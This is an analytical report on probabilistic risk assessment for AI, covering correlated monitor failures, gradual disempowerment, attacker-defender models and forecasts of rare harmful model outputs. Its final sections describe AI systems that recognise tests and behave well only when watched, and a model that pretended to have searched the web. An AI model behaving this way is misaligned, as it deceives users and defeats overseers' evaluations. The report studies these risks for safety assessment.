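A widely used AI model is an obvious common cause of failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of models support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause failures in all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's point of view, also considers what would happen if a developer suddenly withdrew a model that many businesses relied on. It adds that the danger is reduced because providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

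A backup model is useful when a provider's service goes down, but less useful when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

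Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

where r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0 this is 1 percent, with r = 0.2 it is 2.8 percent, and with r = 0.77 it is 7.9 percent. Monitoring is a different task from forecasting, so the true correlation may be higher or lower, but at 0.77 the second monitor would add very little.

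Separate development does not guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures.

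### How nuclear analysts count common causes

Rasmussen's team had to look for common causes largely by studying the plant. Today's analysts can also use records of past failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the usual method. For a group of m similar components, analysts count the failure events that disabled exactly k of them, nₖ, and divide by the number of all failure events in the group:

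αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

For a pair of motor-driven pumps that have to start on demand, α₂ is about 1.07 percent. Suppose each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, we would expect both pumps to fail together once in a million attempts to start both. But those attempts will produce about 2,000 failure events, and 1.07 percent of them, about 21, will disable both pumps, so the common cause makes the loss of both pumps about 21 times as frequent.

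The proportion is also higher for failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as fire or debris (3.47 percent), than for faults of design, manufacture or installation (1.52 percent).

This method needs data, and even the nuclear industry is running short of it. American plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make future estimates harder. AI assessors have no comparable record of safeguards that failed together.

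They would also have trouble choosing the groups. NRC guidance groups components by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For AI, the manufacturer may be a poor guide. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Requiring safeguards to come from different companies could therefore make them seem more independent than they are.

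When one digital control system runs many components in a nuclear plant, Ma and colleagues recommend that analysts include that dependence in the diagram instead of relying on a ratio. By the same logic, the failure of an AI model used by hospitals, banks and power companies should appear in a fault tree as one event connected to all three, not as three separate failures.

### Dependence in a Bayesian network

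A Bayesian network can show how scenarios depend on one another. Each variable is a node with several possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. The analyst assigns starting probabilities to the states of each node that has no incoming arrows. For every other node, the analyst fills in a table of probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

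The network for the two-step attack has three nodes, one for the AI's hacking ability and one for each step, with an arrow from ability to each step. Ability is high or low with equal odds, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if ability is high and 0.1 if it is low. The network gives the correct 41 percent probability that both steps succeed, and it can also be updated with new evidence. If the first step succeeds, the probability of high ability rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the probability that the second step succeeds rises from 50 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent.

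*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using networks of this kind to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous. Many developers already have thresholds, but these often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that two evaluators could interpret differently. Analysts would instead break each threshold down into measurable variables. The network's final node has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and their probabilities change as test results and incident reports come in. A high enough probability of "intolerable" could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

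Their example is phishing. The variables include how easily criminals can access a model, how convincing its messages are and how well countermeasures work. Analysts could fix the final node at "intolerable" and work backwards to the most likely causes, or vary one input at a time to see which has the largest effect. These uses are promising, but they need a network whose structure is roughly right. Jackson and colleagues admit that the data are often missing, that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to increase sales, and that somebody has to keep the network up to date. Analysts also cannot calculate how much risk is intolerable.

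Networks are also limited by the number of probabilities they need. A node with ten two-state parents needs probabilities for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of parent states. If each parent has four states, as one of the phishing variables does, there are more than a million combinations. Analysts can instead estimate correlations directly, but n inputs have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs require 10 correlations and ten require 45.

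Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, which are functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one, as another way to represent dependence. Choosing a copula still requires evidence about how strongly the inputs are related, especially at their extremes. Modeling a single shared cause can be simpler. For ten steps, one "AI ability" node with an arrow to each step replaces 45 pairwise correlations with ten probability tables. This works only if ability is the main thing the steps have in common. The workshop report warns that extra parameters for dependence can be too uncertain to be useful.

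The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop. For example, successful attacks lead companies to spend more on defence, which reduces successful attacks, but the network cannot have arrows in both directions between the two. Analysts can avoid this problem by copying each node for every period, so that attacks in January affect defences in February, which affect attacks in March. Ten variables tracked monthly for a year then become 120 nodes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the alternatives include frequently replacing a static model and simulating the attackers and defenders as individual agents.

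### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Feedback matters even more for harms that build up slowly. Every method so far needs a starting event, such as a broken pipe or a stolen model. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes catastrophes that start this way from gradual ones. On the "decisive" hypothesis, existential risk from AI consists of abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

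Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecurity have weakened institutions and made people distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario still has an initiating event, so it can fit the triplet if the assessor accounts for the condition of society at the time of the attack. Suppose attacks on this scale occur at a constant rate of 0.05 a year. If the chance that one leads to collapse rises from 0.1 to 10 percent as institutions weaken, the frequency of collapse rises a hundredfold, from 0.00005 to 0.005 a year. A list that described only the cyberattack would leave out the weakening of institutions that caused this increase.

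*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe with no starting event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work instead, votes and purchases lose influence and institutions have less reason to look after people. Some states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are already less responsive to their citizens.

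Competition would drive the change, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind. Attempts to correct it could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on a state that no longer needed them. Even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people could permanently lose their influence over the future, and perhaps go extinct if they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

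Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may organise, vote, strike or refuse to use AI, and the trend may stop, reverse or differ between countries. This objection weakens any claim that gradual disempowerment is the likely result of present trends. But opposition might still fail, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons it might become harder, such as automated police that can prevent protests.

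### Can a slow change have a frequency?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* tries to describe gradual loss of control as a sequence from hazard to event to harm. Capable AI comes into wide use, displaces human labour, and leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. The event is the displacement of labour, which could take decades and has no obvious date, so nobody can count how many times a year it happens.

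Kaplan and Garrick's imagined repetitions still make some sense here, but they would give the proportion of histories in which people end up powerless rather than a yearly rate.

One way to get a rate is to describe society as a series of states. Suppose people start out influential and have a 5 percent chance each year of becoming dependent on AI systems. While dependent, they have a 2 percent chance each year of losing their influence for good. After 50 years, the probability of permanent loss is 44 percent. If they also have a 10 percent chance of recovering in each year of dependence, as Jedlička's objection suggests they might, the probability falls to 24 percent. The model gives a probability for every year and makes the disagreement over opposition explicit.

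The method is sound, but the figures are invented, and a realistic version would need many more. If the economy, the state and culture could each be in one of three conditions, there would be 27 combinations and 702 possible moves between them. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one system to affect the others, so an assessor could not safely treat the three as independent.

An assessor could also choose a threshold and estimate when society will cross it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could be used for this, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Suppose this share is 10 percent today and will rise by either 2 or 5 percentage points a year, with equal odds. It will reach 50 percent in either 20 years or 8, so the probability of crossing a 50 percent threshold within ten years is one half. If the assessor sets the threshold at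 70 percent instead, the crossing takes 30 years or 12, and the ten-year probability is zero, even though the forecast for AI's share of decisions is the same.

The date of a catastrophe can also depend on which event an assessor counts. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 40 percent probability to a gradual and ultimately fatal transfer of control to AI between 2030 and 2040. He expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. An assessor who counted the loss of control would date this catastrophe a decade earlier than one who counted extinction.

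The most meaningful threshold would be the point after which people could no longer regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question. An assessor could treat the threshold's position as uncertain. If thresholds of 50 and 70 percent were equally likely, the ten-year probability in the example would be 25 percent. But the assessor might never be able to check that estimate, because an economy in which people were losing influence could still be growing quickly when it crossed the threshold.

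## What happens when an attacker chooses among the scenarios?

Unlike a slow loss of influence, a deliberate attack has a starting event, but somebody chooses it, perhaps because the defences against it are weak. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its reactor estimates because it had no convincing way to calculate the probability of an attempt. Anyone assessing terrorism or the possible misuse of AI has the same problem.

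Suppose an attack can take any of n routes. If chance decides the route, the probability of success is an average:

q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + qₙvₙ

where qᵢ is the probability that the attack takes route i, and vᵢ is the probability that it succeeds if it does. If the attacker knows every vᵢ and wants only to succeed, the probability of success is simply the largest vᵢ. Strengthening the defences on any route that chance might pick lowers the average, but only strengthening them on the weakest route lowers the maximum.

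### One hundred routes

Suppose there are 100 routes. Defenders have listed 95 of them and built defences, so an attack on any of these succeeds 1 percent of the time. They have missed the other five, where an attack succeeds 50 percent of the time. For an attacker who picks a route at random, the chance of success is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345

or 3.45 percent. An attacker who finds the gap in the list succeeds 50 percent of the time, over 14 times as often. The five missing routes belong in the residual category, which receives 5 percent of the random attacks but all of the informed ones.

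Many attackers have partial knowledge of the defences. Suppose an attacker examines a random sample of the routes and uses the weakest one it finds.

| Routes examined | Chance of finding an unlisted route | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.45% |
| 10 | 42% | 21% |
| 50 | 97% | 49% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

The first row is for a random attacker and the last is for a fully informed one. Every row has the same list of scenarios and the same defences, so an assessor who studied only those could not tell which row applied.

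If the defenders discover four of the five missing routes and defend them as well as the routes they already knew about, the random attacker's chance of success falls from 3.45 to 1.49 percent. An attacker who examines every route still has a 50 percent chance, because one weak route is enough.

### Estimates that change the attack

If the defenders published their list of 95 routes, an attacker could rule those out and look for others. Keeping the list secret would help only partly, since guards, barriers and new rules show what the defenders are worried about.

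*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives two examples of how an estimate can affect what it is supposed to predict. In the first, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defenders are probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore always carries out the attack ranked third, whatever order the experts choose. In the second example, an attacker who is unsure what will work picks the attack the assessment ranks as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would be as accurate as one made by experts.

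Real attackers are unlikely to follow such simple rules, but unlike earthquakes, they can respond to defences. The frequency of each attack scenario therefore depends on the defences d, so Kaplan and Garrick's frequency φᵢ becomes φᵢ(d). An assessor who uses estimated frequencies to choose a defence and then keeps the same estimates has ignored the attackers' response.

### Metal detectors and kidnappings

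Airport security is a well-studied case of such a response. Hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years up to 1972, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. Airports began to screen every passenger on 5 January 1973, and Time magazine soon reported that no domestic airliner had been hijacked in five months. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes, 1978) estimated that without the screening, and with hijackers' chance of arrest unchanged from 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred from 1973 to 1976.

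Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether six policies led terrorists to substitute one kind of attack for another. They used quarterly counts of different kinds of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, and adds a term that switches on when a new policy begins, so it can detect whether a fall in one kind of attack came with a rise in another. They found strong evidence of substitution. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to other complex operations such as kidnapping as one for one. A paper for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares the costs and benefits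 of policies, cites a similar finding that fortifying embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of diplomats.

The total harm can change even if attackers replace each prevented attack with another. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and targeted people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but harmed more people. Airport screening may still have prevented many crimes outright, despite this shift. Landes studied American hijackings, while Enders and Sandler studied transnational terrorism, and an American who hijacked a plane for ransom would not necessarily have kidnapped a diplomat instead.

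The direction of the shift is better established than its size. Many things affected terrorism in the 1970s, so a change that followed a policy may have had another cause. A Public Safety Canada summary of a systematic review reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and may have displaced some attacks, but that there is almost no high-quality research on whether counter-terrorism measures work.

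### The American bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a quantitative assessment of bioterrorism based on the methods of reactor safety. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help the government set priorities. At DHS's request, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the work and reported in 2008.

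The National Academies committee's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes the model as an event tree with 17 stages. The first was how often a group would begin an attack, the second was the type of target, and the third was the agent. Later stages covered how the group would acquire, produce, transport and release the agent. Five stages were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack, and the terrorists decided the outcome of the other twelve. In principle, the tree had about a billion paths.

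The model treated every decision as a chance event. Experts gave a range for the probability that terrorists would choose each option, often given their earlier choices. For each agent, a computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and calculated the expected deaths for each set. A typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion, given the choice of agent, and would lead to tens of thousands of deaths or more.

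The committee objected mainly that the experts' probabilities stayed fixed when the facts about an agent changed. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more deadly than previously thought, the model would raise its estimate of deaths but not the probability that terrorists would choose that agent. Nor would a new vaccine lower the model's probability that they would choose the agent it protected against. The committee argued that the probabilities of attackers' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". To estimate them directly, an expert would have to work through the terrorists' whole decision, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

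The committee also found problems unrelated to the attacker's choices. DHS divided all its results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, but did not report the constant. If better alarms and quarantines cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the published results would not change.

There was also a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group continues until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks after a first success, including that first one, is

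1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the replacement the modellers offered after the committee objected gave 91. Either error would change expected deaths by roughly a factor of ten.

The committee also recommended replacing the ranges with single probabilities, because only the averages affect the final distribution of deaths. This is exactly true at a single fork, but over several forks it also requires the uncertainties to be independent, as the two-step attack showed. Using single probabilities would also mean losing the family of risk curves, which the committee did not expect DHS to need.

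In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee's strongest recommendation was that the government not use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected its faults. The committee also opposed extending the assessment in its existing form to chemical and radioactive threats. It wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defences and try to achieve their own aims. DHS said in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* that it valued the committee's input and would incorporate whatever was credible and substantiated.

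### Can experts put a probability on a choice?

Many American methods for protecting infrastructure were simpler than the bioterrorism model and multiplied three numbers: the threat (the probability of an attack), the vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and the consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that this ignores correlations between the three. Suppose a building is poorly guarded on half of all days and well guarded on the rest. An attack would succeed 90 percent of the time on a poorly guarded day and 10 percent of the time on a well guarded one. An attacker strikes on 2 percent of the poorly guarded days and never on the others. Multiplying the average threat of 1 percent a day by the average vulnerability of 50 percent gives a 0.5 percent daily chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.02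 × 0.9 = 0.9 percent, because the attacker strikes only when the building is poorly guarded.

Cox also pointed out that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget. He recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, whether they concern a pump's failure or a terrorist's actions. Intelligence agencies watch terrorists' activities, motives and abilities, so an event tree can represent informed beliefs about what they will do. The expected losses calculated from it would then be a useful first indication of risk.

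Brown and Cox replied that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what defenders know. In one of their examples, the defender has records of two types of past attacks. The attackers also know that elite teams carried out some of the attacks and ordinary teams carried out the rest.

| Team | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
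| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **Both** | **505 of 1,100 (46%)** | **110 of 1,011 (11%)** |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for each kind of team. It looks safer in the bottom row only because elite teams have rarely tried it. The defender sees just that row and concludes that A is four times as dangerous. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and both kinds of team switch to B, each will succeed about twice as often as it used to with A.

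Another of their examples concerns research that the attacker has yet to do. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of working and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and a success kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one type of attack or to 200,000 for both. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the obvious plan is to defend against B alone. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will try A instead. The expected number of lives saved is then

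defend against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

defend against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Defending against both is better, although nothing the defender knows about either attack has changed.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender faces the lowest risk if the attacker can research both options, because the attacker will then give up if neither would work. But those attacks would have failed anyway, and by Brown and Cox's own figures, the research increases the risk. A fully informed attacker succeeds 72 percent of the time, because at least one option works that often. An attacker who can't do any research always tries B and succeeds only 60 percent of the time.

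The example also gives some support to Ezell and colleagues. A defender can assign a probability to the attacker's ability to research B. If the attacker can't do that research, defending against B alone saves 540,000 lives and defending against both saves 480,000. Defending against both is the better plan if the probability is above 62.5 percent, and defending against B alone is better if it is lower. Probability works here because it describes what the attacker might know, and the analyst then calculates what the attacker would choose.

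Brown and Cox think that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge when estimating the probability of an attack "may be worse than useless" if the terrorists know things the analysts do not. This is a good objection to probabilities that experts estimate directly, without a model of the attacker's decision. It is weaker against event trees in general, since analysts could recalculate the probabilities for every defence under consideration, though the DHS model did not do that.

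### Attacker-defender models

The National Academies committee suggested several ways to represent attackers who choose among scenarios. One is red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to defeat the defences. It is fairly cheap and can reveal options that nobody had considered, but it does not show how to divide money between defences.

A decision tree keeps much of the event tree, but where the terrorists make a choice, it assumes they take the branch with the highest expected damage instead of assigning each branch a probability. Suppose experts give a 90 percent probability to attack A, which would kill 500 people on average, and 10 percent to attack B, which would kill 1,000.

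| Defence | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 1,000 |
| Cuts deaths from A to 100 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Cuts deaths from B to 100 | 460 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, the defence against A looks four times as useful as the defence against B. But if the attacker chooses the deadlier option, the defence against A saves nobody and the defence against B saves 500 people.

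The committee's most elaborate proposal was a three-stage model. The defender chooses investments d that are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack a that does the most damage. The defender then responds with the best available measures m, such as vaccines already in storage. The defender's problem is to find

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

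In the model, the attacker sees the investments, can work out the damage from each option, and wants to maximise the same damage the defender wants to minimise. The committee considered this a cautious assumption, since an attacker with other aims would do less of that damage. An attacker who misjudged the options would also do less.

The caution applies only to attacks in the model. In the example with 100 routes, a model that contained only the 95 listed routes would give a worst case of 1 percent, while the real worst case is 50 percent. Modelling the attacker's choice does not fill the gaps in the list, and it makes them more important.

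If the defender can hide some decisions, game theory can produce probabilities for both sides. Suppose one guard can protect only one of two buildings. An attack on an unguarded building causes a loss of 300 at the first and 100 at the second, and an attack on a guarded one causes no loss. The defender does best to guard the first building 75 percent of the time, at random, so that the expected loss is 75 whichever building the attacker chooses. The attacker does best to attack the first building only 25 percent of the time, because the guard is usually there. If the loss at the second building rises to 200, the defender should guard the first building 60 percent of the time and the attacker should attack it 40 percent of the time. No expert has to estimate these probabilities, but they are correct only if both sides know the losses and calculate well.

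### When the attacker's aims are unknown

One method the committee suggested allows for uncertainty about those costs by generating many versions of the game with different random values, solving each, and counting how often each decision is best. Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, goes further by not assuming that the two sides know each other's aims or beliefs. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, know and be able to do, then works out what each possible attacker would choose.

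Suppose the defender in the A and B example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the attacker wants as many deaths as possible and will use B, a 30 percent chance that the attacker will use A because it is easier, and a 10 percent chance that the attacker can do neither. The expected toll is then 750 deaths. If a new defence cuts the deaths from B to 100, the attacker who wants the most deaths switches to A. The probability of A rises to 90 percent, and the expected toll falls to 450.

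This method fits Kaplan and Garrick's definition fairly well, because it produces a probability for each scenario under each defence. Its weakness is the evidence for the 60, 30 and 10 percent estimates. The attacker may also be trying to predict the defender, who then needs beliefs about the attacker's beliefs about the defender, and so on. Analysts have to stop at some point, usually after one or two rounds, and make a simpler assumption about the next round.

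Experts can disagree widely about such inputs, as they do about nuclear terrorism. Their estimates of the yearly probability of an attack have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. The National Academies' 2023 study of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism found that analysts had used many methods, each with strengths and weaknesses. It concluded that the results depend heavily on assumptions, which analysts need to state clearly, and that the process of assessing these risks needs to be as important as the results. In nuclear war, each side is both attacker and defender. A country that builds missile defences may reduce the damage from its enemy's current weapons but give the enemy a reason to build more.

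### People who misuse AI

These models suit some of the choices that criminals make with AI. Thieves and ransomware gangs want money, attack often, and leave records of whom they target and what they earn. Analysts can estimate how gangs weigh a victim's wealth against its defences, then check whether the gangs switch targets as predicted when one industry improves its security. Groups that want to kill millions of people are much harder to model because there are few to study and their aims may not be consistent. Analysts could still work out which methods such a group could carry out, even if they could not defend a figure for how often one will try. Planners can also assume that an attack will happen and focus on limiting the harm.

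Assessors can also include the attacker's choice of AI model. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of success with the most capable model, 6 percent with the best model that anyone can download, and 2 percent without AI. If a safeguard makes the most capable model useless to the attacker and the attacker switches to the downloadable one, the chance of success falls only to 6 percent. An assessor who assumed that the attacker would work without AI would report a fall to 2 percent. The safeguard is still worth having, but its value depends on what other developers have released, which the company that built the safeguard may not control.

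Jackson and colleagues point out that the designers of existing cybersecurity frameworks had human attackers with fairly stable characteristics in mind. These frameworks cannot represent rapid improvements in AI that make a known weakness easier to exploit, or AI systems that carry out attacks themselves. A system that adapts to its own assessment is another problem.

Better AI can make routes feasible for people who previously lacked the skill to use them. Suppose an amateur can use only 20 of the 100 routes, all of them defended, and so has a 1 percent chance of success. If AI makes ten more routes feasible and one of them is unlisted, an amateur who finds it has a 50 percent chance. That is a fiftyfold increase, even though the number of feasible routes grew by only half.

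AI can also make the search faster. In the earlier table, an attacker who examines 50 routes instead of 10 raises the chance of success from 21 to 49 percent without becoming better at carrying out the attack. A test of how well an AI model performs a fixed task would not measure this effect, because the tester has already chosen the route.

Defenders can also use AI to search. If they find and defend four of the five missing routes, an attacker who examines 10 routes has about a 6 percent chance of success, down from 21 percent, and one who examines 50 has about a 25 percent chance, down from 49 percent. These gains depend on defending the routes before attackers reach them. In computer security, an AI system may find a flaw in minutes, but installing the repair on every affected machine can take months.

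## What happens when the AI system itself responds to being assessed?

Human attackers watch the defences and change their plans. An AI system might likewise behave differently when people test it than when they use it. Frequencies work best when the model stays fixed and doesn't behave differently under test, the test queries resemble those in use, and people can count the behaviour they are worried about.

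### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. A harmful answer that never appeared in the test could then appear every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such answers from the small test.

A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. A test can therefore still show how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed.

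Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then apply the formula to values of n far larger than in the test.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries suggests that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Making n ten times larger shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, each further factor of ten shrinks it by a quarter of its current value.

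| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The developer should therefore expect about a 1 in 18 chance that a million queries will include one that produces the harmful answer. Harm can also become likely when many queries each carry a very small risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

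Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of numbers of queries, the method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical queries. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although the option a model chooses between two written answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

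An error of a factor of ten is small compared with the disagreements over how likely catastrophe is. Newer methods also need fewer queries to measure rare behaviours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference in probability. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 in the unsafe version and 0.00002 in the original, each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence.

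In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare bad behaviour in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeat. If they kept the worst tenth three times and 40 percent of the final group crossed the danger threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models give extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The estimates varied substantially with the kind of prompt, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

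### How well do test rates carry over?

The frequency in use, φ_use, can differ from the frequency in tests, φ_test, by some factor c:

φ_use = c × φ_test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which makes c equal to 1 if the model also responds to both in the same way. They leave for later research what happens when users change their queries in response to the model.

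For common behaviours, developers can measure c after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the rates with those in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

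The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned its use of a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, so c was about 21. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. A test rate can therefore be badly wrong even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

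Catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to check by simulating conversations. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

### A thousand clean tests

The value of c could be far larger if a system recognises tests and behaves well in them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from each traditional kind of test, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name seem to have made the tests easy to spot.

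A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not change its behaviour when it does. But OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

Suppose assessors consider three possible systems. The first never does anything harmful. The second, the "indifferent" system, does something harmful in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it. The third, the "test-aware" system, recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in them, but does something harmful in 1 percent of all other tasks. The assessors run 1,000 tests and see no harm.

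The indifferent system would pass all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. The test-aware system would fail to recognise only about ten of them as tests, so it would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. The last column follows from Bayes' theorem.

| System | Probability before | Chance of 1,000 clean tests | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 90% | 100% | 95.2% |
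| Indifferent | 5% | 0.004% | 0.0002% |
| Test-aware | 5% | 90% | 4.8% |

The tests practically rule out the indifferent system and leave the probability of the test-aware one almost unchanged. If the system then does a million tasks a year, the assessors should expect an average of about 480 harmful acts a year, which combines a 4.8 percent chance of about 10,000 with a 95.2 percent chance of none. Assessors who had never considered a test-aware system, and had given its 5 percent to the harmless one, would expect 0.02 harmful acts a year.

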